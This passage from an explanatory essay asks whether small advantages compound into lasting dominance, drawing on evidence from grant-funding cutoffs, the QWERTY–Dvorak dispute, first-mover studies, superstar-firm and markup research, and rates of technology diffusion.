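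### Just above and just below the line

Grant competitions sometimes hand out early success almost at random. The Dutch national research council scores recent PhDs who apply for a €250,000 grant and funds everyone above a cutoff. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, whose scores were nearly identical.

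About 26% of the narrow winners later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Over eight years the winners received about €180,000 more in further grants, bringing their total to more than double the losers'. About 28% of the winners became full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. Applicants with neighbouring ranks on the same side of the funding cutoff did about equally well later, so the grant, rather than ability, probably caused the gap between winners and losers.

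Part of the gap arose because fewer losers applied for a mid-career grant, 40% compared with 59% of the winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at the same rate as the losers who did apply, about 15% would have won. The remaining 11 points of the gap came from the winners' higher success rate when they applied.

Bol and colleagues found that winning a grant brought more money and a better position, but they found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff. For cognitive advantages, this is a weak form of increasing returns, since the extra money didn't visibly produce more ideas.

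Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found something similar among 814 finalists for awards from the UK's Medical Research Council. Winners later raised more money than losers, but overall there was no clear difference in publications or citations. Among women, however, winners attracted more citations than losers. They compared winners with losers who had similar backgrounds and publication records, not with people who fell just below a funding cutoff. The panel may still have picked better scientists based on qualities the data don't capture, but that should have made the winners look more productive.

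The effect on later funding may be smaller elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, studied 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners won later funding, compared with 15% of early losers. Among those close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the overall gap therefore seems to reflect differences between applicants that existed before the first decision. Early winners applied again more often, but reviewers didn't clearly give them better scores.

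Narrowly missing a grant may even appear to help a scientist. Physics World reports that young scientists who narrowly missed funding from the US National Institutes of Health received 19% more citations over the next five years than those who narrowly won it. But those who missed out were also 13% more likely to disappear from the agency's records, so the ones who remained may have been an unusually good group. Traag and colleagues found the same apparent benefit among people who reapplied, but no clear difference when they included those who didn't.

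### Papers already in print

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, also separated reputation from quality, by looking at papers that scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research charity. A paper can't improve after publication, so if it attracts more citations after the appointment than similar papers by scientists who weren't appointed, the author's new status is the likely reason.

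According to The Scientist, the comparison covered more than 3,600 papers by 424 appointees, and papers from just before the appointment got 12% more citations than expected. Azoulay and colleagues call the boost small and short-lived. It was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had relatively low status. Some of the boost may not come from status, since the institute could have chosen people whose work was about to become popular anyway.

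A 12% boost can't explain much of the 50-fold difference in output that Shockley found between scientists. Even ten such boosts, compounded, would only triple a scientist's citations.

### A simulation with three events per career

Some researchers give luck a much larger role. Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), in *Talent vs Luck*, simulated the careers of 1,000 people over 40 years. Talent follows a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital and stays in one place on a map, while 250 lucky and 250 unlucky events move across it at random. A person who meets an unlucky event loses half their capital. A person who meets a lucky one doubles their capital with a probability equal to their talent, so a talent of 0.7 gives a 70% chance.

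At the end of a typical run, the richest 20 people had 44% of all the capital. The richest person had 2,560 units of capital and a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, with a talent of 0.89, had 0.625 units. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that the factor behind enormous success is "just pure luck".

The model's rules make this result almost inevitable. People meet only about three events in a career, of which 1.35 on average are lucky, and talent matters only for the lucky ones. A person one standard deviation above average in talent therefore gets 0.135 extra doublings in 40 years, which is worth about 10% more capital, while a single event can double or halve it. Only about 23 in 1,000 people are more than two standard deviations above average, while 683 are within one, so the luckiest person will usually come from the middle.

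Talent in the simulation doesn't help anyone find opportunities or avoid disasters. Even having an innovative idea counts as a lucky event, so clever people have ideas no more often than anyone else. The simulation therefore leaves out much of what a cognitive edge would do. Talent would also matter more if people met more events. With 1,000 events each instead of three, a person with a talent of 0.7 would finish ahead of a person with 0.6 about 90% of the time.

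The simulation shows that extreme wealth doesn't require extreme talent. But Pluchino and colleagues chose how strong luck would be, so their results can't show how often real fortunes come from luck.

### Extreme results and long records

The most successful performers may be less able than the moderately successful ones. Suppose 1,000 careful investment funds earn an average of 8% a year, and luck typically moves each fund's return by 5 points. Another 1,000 reckless funds earn an average of only 3%, but luck typically moves their returns by 15 points. Among funds that earn between 8% and 13% in a given year, about 341 are careful and 117 are reckless. Among those that earn more than 23%, about one is careful and 91 are reckless.

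Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu made this kind of argument in a 2012 paper whose title gives the condition, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. If all the funds took the same risks, a higher return would always be a sign of a better fund. But a firm that dominates its industry may have got there by betting everything on one product, and the firms that lost similar bets may no longer exist.

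A long record is better evidence of ability than a single success. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) described scientific careers as a combination of a stable individual factor and random timing, so that a scientist's greatest success could come early or late. Suppose one scientist's papers do 20% better than another's on average, while luck typically multiplies or divides a paper's citations by 2.7. The better scientist comes out ahead 55% of the time when we compare one paper by each, and 90% of the time when we compare the typical success of 100 papers by each.

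A stable factor isn't necessarily ability, though. A well-equipped laboratory or a famous name could improve the reception of everything a scientist publishes.

### Reading dominance backwards

An observer who sees only the outcome learns little about who was better. If the observer knows that one of the two rivals is better by 1 point of skill, but not which one, the odds that the leader is the better rival are the fourth root of the ratio of the leader's size to the other's. This result comes from comparing each possible history with its mirror image, as in Arthur's model.

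If the leader is ten times as large, the odds are 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance, that it is the better one. If it is 100 times as large, the chance is 76%. Even if it is 10,000 times as large, there is one chance in 11 that it is the worse of the two. These figures don't depend on the number of rounds, although large leads are more common after many rounds. The fourth root comes from dividing the edge by the square of the luck (0.01/0.20² = 1/4), so a larger edge or less luck would make a lead more informative.

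Positive feedback usually makes the inference even weaker, because a lucky early lead leads to further growth. A historian who credits a dominant firm or country with better thinking therefore needs evidence of that thinking from before it got ahead, and also has to look for rivals that thought just as well and lost.

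## Case histories of technical standards and first movers

In Arthur's model, a technology can win a market through early luck and then keep it even against a better competitor. Economists disagree about whether this has ever happened, and much of the debate has been about typewriter keyboards.

### How QWERTY won, according to David

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), starts with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who was by David's count the 52nd person to invent the typewriter. In Sholes's machine, metal typebars swung up to hit the paper from below and tended to jam when keys were struck in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, with a layout close to today's QWERTY.

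QWERTY had only a small lead in 1880, with about 5,000 machines in the United States, and rival machines soon did without typebars. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had a home row of DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these typebar-free machines began offering QWERTY as well.

David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was designed for Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that most offices had. Changing the keys on a machine became cheap, but retraining a typist remained expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David calls QWERTY's initial lead "very slender" and thinks expectations about which layout would win may have been enough to make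 it the standard.

David also argued that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. His main evidence was the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had supposedly shown that retraining a typist on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

### Was the Dvorak keyboard better?

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was better than QWERTY. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a magazine version of the paper published in Reason, they describe their search for the Navy report on Dvorak. Several libraries had no copy, and they got one from an organisation called Dvorak International, based in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

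The Navy had retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak layout and given 18 others more training on QWERTY. The Dvorak group's speed rose by 75% and the QWERTY group's by 28%. But the report calculated these gains differently, comparing the first and last tests for the Dvorak group and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests, by itself, cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also learned that Dvorak, who owned the patent on the layout, had run the experiment himself.

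Later studies were much less favourable to his layout.

| Study | Training on Dvorak | Speed compared with the typists' old QWERTY speed |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 75% faster |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | Over 100 hours | The same |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 2.6% faster |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | 2.4% slower |

The Navy's typists started at 32 words a minute, below the Navy's own standard, so they had a lot of room to improve on any keyboard. Earle Strong's 1956 study had the best comparison group. Ten typists trained on the Dvorak layout until they regained their old speed. They and ten equally skilled QWERTY typists then continued training, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Strong's study is also small, and Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz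 and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert concludes that QWERTY is somewhat worse than Dvorak, but by much less than David believed. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage for Dvorak of 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%.

Even if an advantage of this size is real, a typist needs a long time to recover the hours spent retraining. Suppose she does no useful work during 100 hours of retraining and is 5% faster afterwards. She then has to type for 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to make up the loss. With a 10% advantage it would take six months. A professional typist might still gain from switching, but David points out that an employer has little reason to pay for a skill that the typist can take to another firm. And if Strong was right, she would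 have gained more by spending the 100 hours practising on QWERTY.

### Was it an accident?

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute a popular story that QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, used it to win a typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888. Such contests were common, and other keyboards did well in them. In 1889 *The New York Times* reported that Thomas Osborne had typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

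Puffert thinks this refutes the popular story but not David's, which depends on who taught touch typing. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but they give no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was taking over.

The newest reply is that QWERTY won on merit. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that Sholes prevented jams by giving neighbouring typebars letters that rarely occur together in English. In their test, typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would use neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout on the same machine.

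This is good evidence that QWERTY suited the machine of 1873. It is weaker evidence about Sholes's intentions, because some 600 letters and other documents from the inventors and their associates hardly mention the keyboard's design. Galbraith and Kay take this as a sign that the principle was a trade secret.

The advantage also largely disappeared when a different kind of typewriter took over around 1900. Galbraith and Kay think QWERTY survived because no other layout is enough of an improvement, and they note that few people switch even though software can now rearrange any computer keyboard for free. But typists would still have to relearn the keys, and David's argument never depended on the cost of changing the machine, so the failure to switch is consistent with both explanations.

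### What would count as harmful lock-in

Economists call an outcome path-dependent if it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence, according to how much harm it does:

- **First degree:** history decided the outcome, but the outcome is no less efficient than the alternatives. It makes little difference whether a country drives on the left or the right, for example.
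- **Second degree:** another outcome would have been better, but nobody could have known this at the time, or switching now would cost more than it is worth.
- **Third degree:** a better outcome is available at a worthwhile cost, and people still fail to reach it.

They count only the third degree as a market failure and doubt that anyone has documented a case of it. If people could profit from a change, someone should find a way to organise it, for instance by selling the better product below cost until enough people have adopted it. On the evidence above, QWERTY is probably a mild case of the second degree.

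David's critics had asked why a company with 3,000 typists had not switched to Dvorak if it was better. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999), he objects that this reasoning is circular because it assumes the point in dispute, that markets correct their own failures.

Britain's coal wagons may be a case of the third degree. They were small and badly maintained, and collieries owned many of them, while the railways owned the track. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Peter Scott that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. No single railway could gain much until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law required compensation for their owners. Britain replaced the wagons only after nationalising both industries in the 1940s. The case remains uncertain because Scott did not calculate whether changing the ownership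 rules earlier would have been worth the cost.

The three degrees measure harm to society as a whole. Puffert points out that they don't cover who wins, and that a firm can take all the profits in an industry even if its product is as good as any other. A small edge could therefore lead to dominance without any harmful lock-in.

### Videotape, railways and reactors

**VHS and Betamax.** Sony's Betamax video recorder came out before JVC's VHS, but VHS overtook it. Puffert summarises a 1992 study by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, which traces the early lead of VHS to three decisions. JVC shared its system with several large competitors, the group quickly built a lot of manufacturing capacity, and JVC chose a larger cassette that played for longer. Early Betamax cassettes couldn't hold a whole American football game.

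Manufacturers and distributors then backed VHS because they saw others backing it. Video shops later stocked more films for the system with more users, and Sony eventually gave up on Betamax. But the rental market developed only after VHS was well ahead, so Betamax had already lost its lead before the strongest network effect could protect it.

VHS was probably not the worse product. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that buyers wanted its longer playing time, and Liebowitz later added that the larger cassette allowed a better picture for any given playing time. This case comes closest of all to a small cognitive edge growing into dominance, since JVC judged the market somewhat better and VHS became the standard. But JVC had already given up some of the gains by sharing the system with its competitors.

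**Railway gauges.** More than half of the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with this gauge on a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle, and he used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Builders then gave new lines the same gauge as the lines they connected to.

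Many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge, but not by enough to justify converting the track. Puffert finds that the variety of gauges has cost far more than the standard gauge's narrower width. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, before its railways agreed on one. Spain still has a different gauge from France because conversion would cost about $5 billion. Better planning would have required someone in the 1830s to foresee that local lines would one day form international networks, and nobody did.

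**Nuclear reactors.** Most civilian reactors use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this light-water design won because the US Navy had already developed it for submarines. During the Cold War, the American government wanted to demonstrate peaceful nuclear power quickly and cared less about finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then gained so much experience with the design that it became the sensible choice for each new plant.

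Cowan thought that other reactor designs might have been better if they had received as much development. This is much harder to check than the claim about keyboards, because a typist can try the Dvorak layout in a few weeks, while nobody has spent decades building and improving the rejected reactors on the same scale.

### How often pioneers stay ahead

A first-mover advantage comes from starting earlier, regardless of whether the pioneer is better. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) gives the standard list of reasons to expect one. A pioneer can build a technological lead, take scarce assets such as good locations before anyone else, and gain customers who would find it expensive or difficult to switch.

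The same paper lists four advantages of coming later. A follower can use what the pioneer paid to discover, and it can wait until uncertainty about the technology and the market is resolved. New technology may also help it enter the market, and the pioneer may be too inflexible to respond. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip on entrepreneurs*, Lieberman has since become perhaps the field's most vocal sceptic.

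Early statistics seemed to favour pioneers, but they came from studies that typically asked the leading companies of the time whether they had been first. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reports that in such studies, firms that called themselves pioneers had 30% of the sales in their product category. Pioneers that had gone out of business couldn't answer, and a successful company might claim to have been first when it had only outlived the actual pioneer.

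Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, corrected for this by identifying pioneers from documents written at the time. Their later survey, described in the Los Angeles Times, drew on 1,500 articles and 275 books about products such as colas, nappies and video recorders. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed. Even if the surviving pioneers averaged 30% of sales, counting the failures as zero would lower the average for all pioneers to about 16%.

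The firms that did best in the long run led the market while it was first growing. On average they entered about 13 years after the pioneers, according to *Market Entry*, a set of course notes. So even a head start that long was often not enough to stay ahead, at least in consumer goods.

The 47% failure rate for pioneers may be too high. One critic told the Los Angeles Times that many start-ups disappear because their owners sell them at a profit. The rate also depends on how broadly researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower in copiers, but it could count as a pioneer in a more narrowly defined market. And the rate alone doesn't show that starting early is a disadvantage, since many later entrants fail too.

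How long an early lead lasts seems to depend on the product, and a lead seems to protect pioneers least in markets where having a better product matters most. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 product categories, found that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later entrants benefited more from newer technology. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared more about quality, and better where buyers cared more about variety.

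### The path nobody took

Case histories are valuable mainly because they can establish the order of events. Cusumano and colleagues could rule out video rental as the origin of VHS's lead because they knew that the lead came before the rental market. Final market shares alone would not have shown this.

However, economists chose QWERTY because it looked like a strange survivor, and a standard that is quickly replaced by a better one attracts much less attention. Liebowitz and Margolis list several such replaced standards in Reason. On personal computers, for instance, the operating system DOS replaced CP/M, and Windows then replaced DOS. A collection of famous cases can't show how common lock-in is unless someone also counts the standards that were replaced.

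Historians also can't observe what would have happened if the loser had won. David accepts that a full model of the alternative is rarely feasible, but he thinks this is as much a problem for people who assume that the market chose well. His more modest test is whether a historian can show that several stable outcomes were possible and that whatever decided between them had little to do with the consequences that matter now. Stephenson's choice of gauge passes this test easily. QWERTY is a harder case if Galbraith and Kay are right that it was the best layout for its machine.

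Researchers can run both paths in a laboratory. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested how often people stay with an inferior product and found no cases. Van de Rijt produced lock-in, but only when he limited which options newcomers could choose.

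## Firm statistics: superstar companies and how long leaders last

Government statistics are a better guide than famous cases like QWERTY to how common lasting dominance is, because they cover almost every firm, including those historians have ignored. Economists have used them to measure how much of an industry its leading firms control and how long the same firms stay in front. The two measures can move in opposite directions, since an industry may have one dominant firm this decade and a different one the next.

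### The superstar-firm hypothesis

A superstar firm is a highly productive firm that captures a large share of its industry's sales. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argue that such firms have grown since the 1980s because markets now reward productivity more. For example, if buyers can easily compare prices online, more of them go to the firm with the best offer, and the least productive firms close. Network effects or expensive software that pays off only for large firms could have the same result.

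Autor and colleagues used data from 1982 to 2012 from the US Economic Census, which surveys businesses every five years. The data cover 676 industries in six sectors that account for about 80% of American employment and output. On average, the four largest firms in an industry had 43% of its sales in manufacturing and 22% in retail. Their share rose by about 1 percentage point every five years in manufacturing and 2.3 points in retail. It also rose in the other four sectors.

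Concentration can rise for many reasons, so the paper also looks at the labour share, the part of a firm's value added that goes to its workers. Highly productive firms tend to have a low labour share because they set prices further above their costs. Suppose two firms have equal value added, and one pays out 70% of it in wages while the other pays out 40%. If the second grows until it produces 70% of their combined value added, their combined labour share falls from 55% to 49%, although neither firm's own labour share has changed.

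Most of the fall in US manufacturing came from shifts of this kind.

| Source of the change, 1982–2012 | Change in labour share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average surviving firm | −2.93 |
| Shifts of business between surviving firms | −13.15 |
| Firms that closed | −5.14 |
| New firms | +5.15 |
| Total | −16.07 |

In the other five sectors, business also shifted towards firms with low labour shares, while the labour share of the average surviving firm rose. Under a different breakdown, more of the change in labour share comes from falls within firms, mainly the largest ones.

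Autor and colleagues found that industries with rising concentration had faster growth in productivity and patents, whereas they might have stagnated if the leaders had simply faced less competition. But the relationship is very weak. In manufacturing, the correlation between growth in the top four firms' share and productivity growth, after counting all the main inputs, is only 0.055, so productivity growth accounts for less than 1% of the differences between industries in how much concentration rose. Better evidence comes from Europe, where concentration also rose although competition authorities had been tougher on large firms.

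### How large an edge the leaders need

If business moved to more productive firms, productivity growth across the economy should have sped up, but it slowed. Autor and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the winners took large market shares with only "modest productivity advantages". This is close to the claim that a small edge can grow into dominance, but they don't measure the edge.

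A simple model gives an idea of the size required. Suppose a firm that is 1% cheaper than a rival sells *k*% more, where *k* is the same as in the contests at the beginning. This *k* also determines the markup, which is how far the price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. A high *k* means customers leave easily, so a firm can't charge much more than its costs. In the standard version of the model, the most profitable markup is 1/*k*.

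| *k* | Markup | Share of the two firms' sales with a 5% productivity edge | Edge needed to sell four times as much as the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 56% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 62% | 15% |
| 50 | 2% | 92% | 3% |

A small edge wins most of the business only where markups are tiny. Published estimates of the average American markup are about 20% or more, which would put *k* at 5 or lower. A firm with a 5% edge would then sell about 1.3 times as much as its rival.

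Real markets are less uniform than this, since buyers are more sensitive to price for some products than others, and large firms often have higher markups because they are large. But a small productivity edge probably explains only a minor part of the lead of a firm several times as large as its competitors. Something else must have enlarged the edge or protected the firm. Measured productivity can't be used to tell whether the edge or the size came first, because size can make a firm more productive, and high prices can make it look more productive than it is.

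### Market power and the dispute over markups

Leaders might also be pulling ahead because they have less competition. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimate that the average markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median firm's markup didn't change. About a third of the rise came from higher markups at the top, and two-thirds from sales moving to firms with high markups, according to slides by Liang and Stansbury (2019).

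A firm can have a high markup without making a high profit. Microsoft, for example, had to sell Windows for far more than the cost of a disk to recover its development costs. De Loecker and colleagues found that the average profit rate rose from 1% to 8%. Roughly, a product that cost $1 to make sold for $1.21 in 1980 and $1.61 in 2016, and the profit on it rose from 1 cent to 13 cents. The other 28 cents of the price increase would have paid for overheads. Much of the rise in markups could therefore reflect higher fixed costs, even if the estimates are right.

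They may not be. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, report that the result depends on leaving out 27% of the available observations, an omission the original paper doesn't mention. When they include those observations, markups rise much less until late in the period, and almost all of the increase comes from finance and insurance. De Loecker and Eeckhout have replied, and Benkard and colleagues have responded. In *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a survey of the field, De Loecker and Eeckhout maintain that market power has increased since 1980.

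The original data also cover only publicly traded companies, as Equitable Growth points out in *Markups, macroeconomics, and the changing U.S. economy*. The census data include private firms. Using them, Autor and colleagues found that the average price in manufacturing rose from 1.2 to 1.8 times the cost of producing an extra unit by one method, and from 1.31 to 1.53 times by another. Some rise in manufacturing is therefore likely, but its size depends heavily on the method.

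Why markups rise matters more to the question of a cognitive edge than how much they rise. A firm can raise its markup by inventing a cheaper process, which takes better thinking, or by buying its main rival, which doesn't have to. *Rising Market Power*, a review of studies of individual industries, attributes most long-run change to technology. Baker and Scott Morton dispute recent papers that question whether market power has risen and whether weak antitrust enforcement contributed.

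### When followers learn less

A leader's advantage can also grow because rivals have become slower at copying it. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal compared the most productive firms in each industry with the rest, in 24 OECD countries between 2001 and 2013. Productivity kept growing strongly at the leading firms, but the others fell further behind. The researchers inferred that leaders had become better at protecting their advantages.

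Akcigit and Ates (2023) compared this explanation with several others in a model of the US economy. *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism* describes the basic set-up, in which two firms in each market compete to innovate. If the follower learns less from the leader, the gap widens even if the leader has not become better at research. Akcigit and Ates conclude that weaker diffusion from leaders to followers was the main cause of the changes since the 1980s.

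Their conclusion comes from fitting a model, but patent data offer a more direct check. When inventors take longer to cite new patents, ideas are probably spreading more slowly. Autor and colleagues found that where the share of citations arriving in a patent's first five years fell by 10 percentage points, concentration rose by an extra 3.3 points. This could also happen because dominant firms slow the spread of ideas.

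Using a measure of patent quality, Olmstead-Rumsey (2022) finds that small firms' inventions were more incremental in the 2000s than in the 1990s. In her model, this explains most of the rise in concentration. On this account, the gap in thinking widened mostly because the followers' ideas got worse. The IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024) notes that slower population growth reduces the number of new businesses, so there may also be fewer challengers.

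### Software that only large firms can afford

The economist James Bessen thinks leaders are protecting themselves with software they develop for their own use. In *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (2021), he reports that American firms spent $234 billion on custom and in-house software in 2019, nearly as much as they invested in industrial equipment other than computers. The top four firms in each industry have increased their spending on such software eightfold since 2000, far more than the firms just below them, according to *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech* in Becker's Hospital Review.

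Suppose a system costs $10 million a year and cuts a retailer's other costs by 2%. A retailer with $600 million in other costs would save $12 million, so it buys the system, while one with $400 million would save only $8 million and doesn't. The larger retailer can now serve each extra customer 2% more cheaply. If *k* is 5 and it passes on the saving, its sales rise by about 10% relative to its rival's, and it can then justify a more expensive system.

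This is positive feedback, and a small edge could start it by making one firm slightly larger than the other. But the edge matters only until one firm is large enough to buy the system. A firm that reached that size through luck or a merger would gain just as much from the system.

Bessen's work with Erich Denk also points away from the superstar hypothesis. They found that firms' growth has responded less to productivity since 2000, partly because of large firms' investments in software and other intangible assets, according to a summary in Boston University's *Economic Dynamism*. If a more productive firm now grows less than it would have in the 1990s, small advantages help a firm less in the market than they did. This fits the suspicion, raised in Asterisk, that better firms no longer take customers from worse ones so readily.

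### Have the leading firms become larger?

Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *Fading Stars*, dispute that superstar firms have become more important. They found that the 20 American firms with the highest market value in each year since 1960 have become more profitable, but no larger or more productive. These firms contributed about 0.72 percentage points a year to US productivity growth before 2000 and about 0.43 points afterwards. Their follow-up, *Some Facts about Dominant Firms* (2020), also finds no growth in the size of dominant firms worldwide since 1990.

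The disagreement with Autor and colleagues arises partly because the two sides measure different things. A firm can take a larger share of its own industry without taking a larger share of the economy if it leaves other industries. Autor and colleagues found that the largest firm in an industry was active in an average of 13 other industries in 1982, but fewer than nine by 2012. Amazon, which has expanded into one industry after another, is an exception.

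The trend also depends on the starting date. The sales of the 500 largest listed firms fell sharply relative to US output in the 1980s and then rose quickly in the 1990s and 2000s. Oil prices caused some of this, because they inflated oil companies' sales in the 1970s. Without the oil companies, the top firms were clearly larger relative to the economy in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s.

Over a longer period, concentration has clearly increased. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the largest American businesses' share of assets and sales rose persistently over a century. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. Online price comparison and weak antitrust enforcement since the 1980s can't explain a trend that began much earlier. Economies of scale are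 a more likely cause, since concentration rose more in industries with higher fixed costs and more advanced technology.

### How often leaders lose their place

The largest firms as a group gained ground over the century, but individual firms did not always stay among them. AT&T, General Motors and DuPont stood out from the 1950s to the 1980s, and after 2000 Apple and Google displaced General Electric and Coca-Cola, according to the American Economic Association.

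Leaders have recently become harder to displace. In 2000, 66% of the 500 largest listed US firms by sales had also been in the top 500 five years earlier. By 2015, Autor and colleagues found, the figure was 82%. If firms leave at a constant rate within each five-year period, about 8% dropped out each year in the late 1990s and about 4% in the early 2010s. Half of the top 500 would be gone in about eight years at the earlier rate and about 17 years at the later rate. Some departing firms may have merged with others instead of losing to them.

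*Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) measures how often one of an industry's top four firms falls out of the top four. This became more common from 1970 until about 2000 and has since declined sharply. Victor Manuel Bennett found a similar turning point in a different measure of persistence, which was highest in the mid-1980s, fell until about 2000 and then recovered. So leaders' positions have not become steadily safer as computers have spread. Between 1970 and 2000, the leading firms' share of business grew even as they became more likely to lose their positions.

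Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the decline since 2000 to proprietary software. They also examined mergers, research spending, lobbying and economies of scale, but the gap between top and second-tier firms on these measures didn't change at the same time as the decline. They believe the effect of software is causal, though the investments weren't randomly assigned. Higher markups went with more displacement, which is surprising if market power explains the decline. High profits may attract challengers.

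### Firms, economies and states

A firm can control an entire industry and still produce very little of an economy's output. The 676 industries in the census data produce about 80% of US output, so a monopolist in an average-sized industry would produce roughly 0.1% of US output. The largest firms are much bigger than that, but firms with more than 5,000 employees together had only 34% of American employment in 2016, up from 28% in 1987. In Davidson's growth model, a country has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else without trading with them.

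A firm also operates under laws it doesn't make. AT&T dominated American telephones for decades, until the US government broke it up in 1984. Britain nationalised its railways and collieries in the 1940s. Market share alone doesn't give a firm an army or the power to tax. But a firm might avoid being broken up or nationalised by gaining influence over the government, as Kokotajlo suggests a leading AI company could.

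## Records of how fast technical and military leads are copied

A lead can compound only if it grows faster than rivals copy it. Suppose a country is 10% ahead, and being ahead adds 0.2 percentage points a year to its lead. If rivals close 4% of the gap each year, copying removes 0.4 points and the lead shrinks. If they close only 1%, copying removes 0.1 points and the lead grows.

The 4% figure is realistic. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' usage of a typical technology converged at about that rate. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. But these are averages over many countries, and a leader cares mostly about its closest rivals.

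### From one country to another

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that 166 countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. They inferred when each country started using a technology from how its use grew. Use climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep when another's is nearly flat probably started later. In the 2008 version of the paper, they dated the effective adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

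Comin and Hobijn left out nearly a third of the estimates because the method had failed, implying that a country adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. The remaining estimates clearly show newer technologies spreading faster. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. A determined follower can do much better than average. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, but it adopted 20th-century technologies about as quickly as the United States.

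A country can have a technology but use it less than the leader does. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures both adoption and extent of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Its trend lines imply the following figures for an early and a recent invention.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, compared with the West |
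|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

The difference in adoption lags between Western and other countries has almost disappeared, while the difference in how intensively they use new technologies has grown. The trend in intensity is much looser than the trend in lags, accounting for only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West, but it may matter a great deal for income. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the changes in lags and intensity together produce about three-quarters of this increase, and intensity drives the divergence in the 20th century. They don't try to explain why poorer countries use new technologies less, but their results show that a leader can lose its monopoly on a technology within a few years and still pull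 further ahead.

### From one firm to another

Firms in the same industry copy each other faster than most countries do. The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly information reached their rivals. He found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

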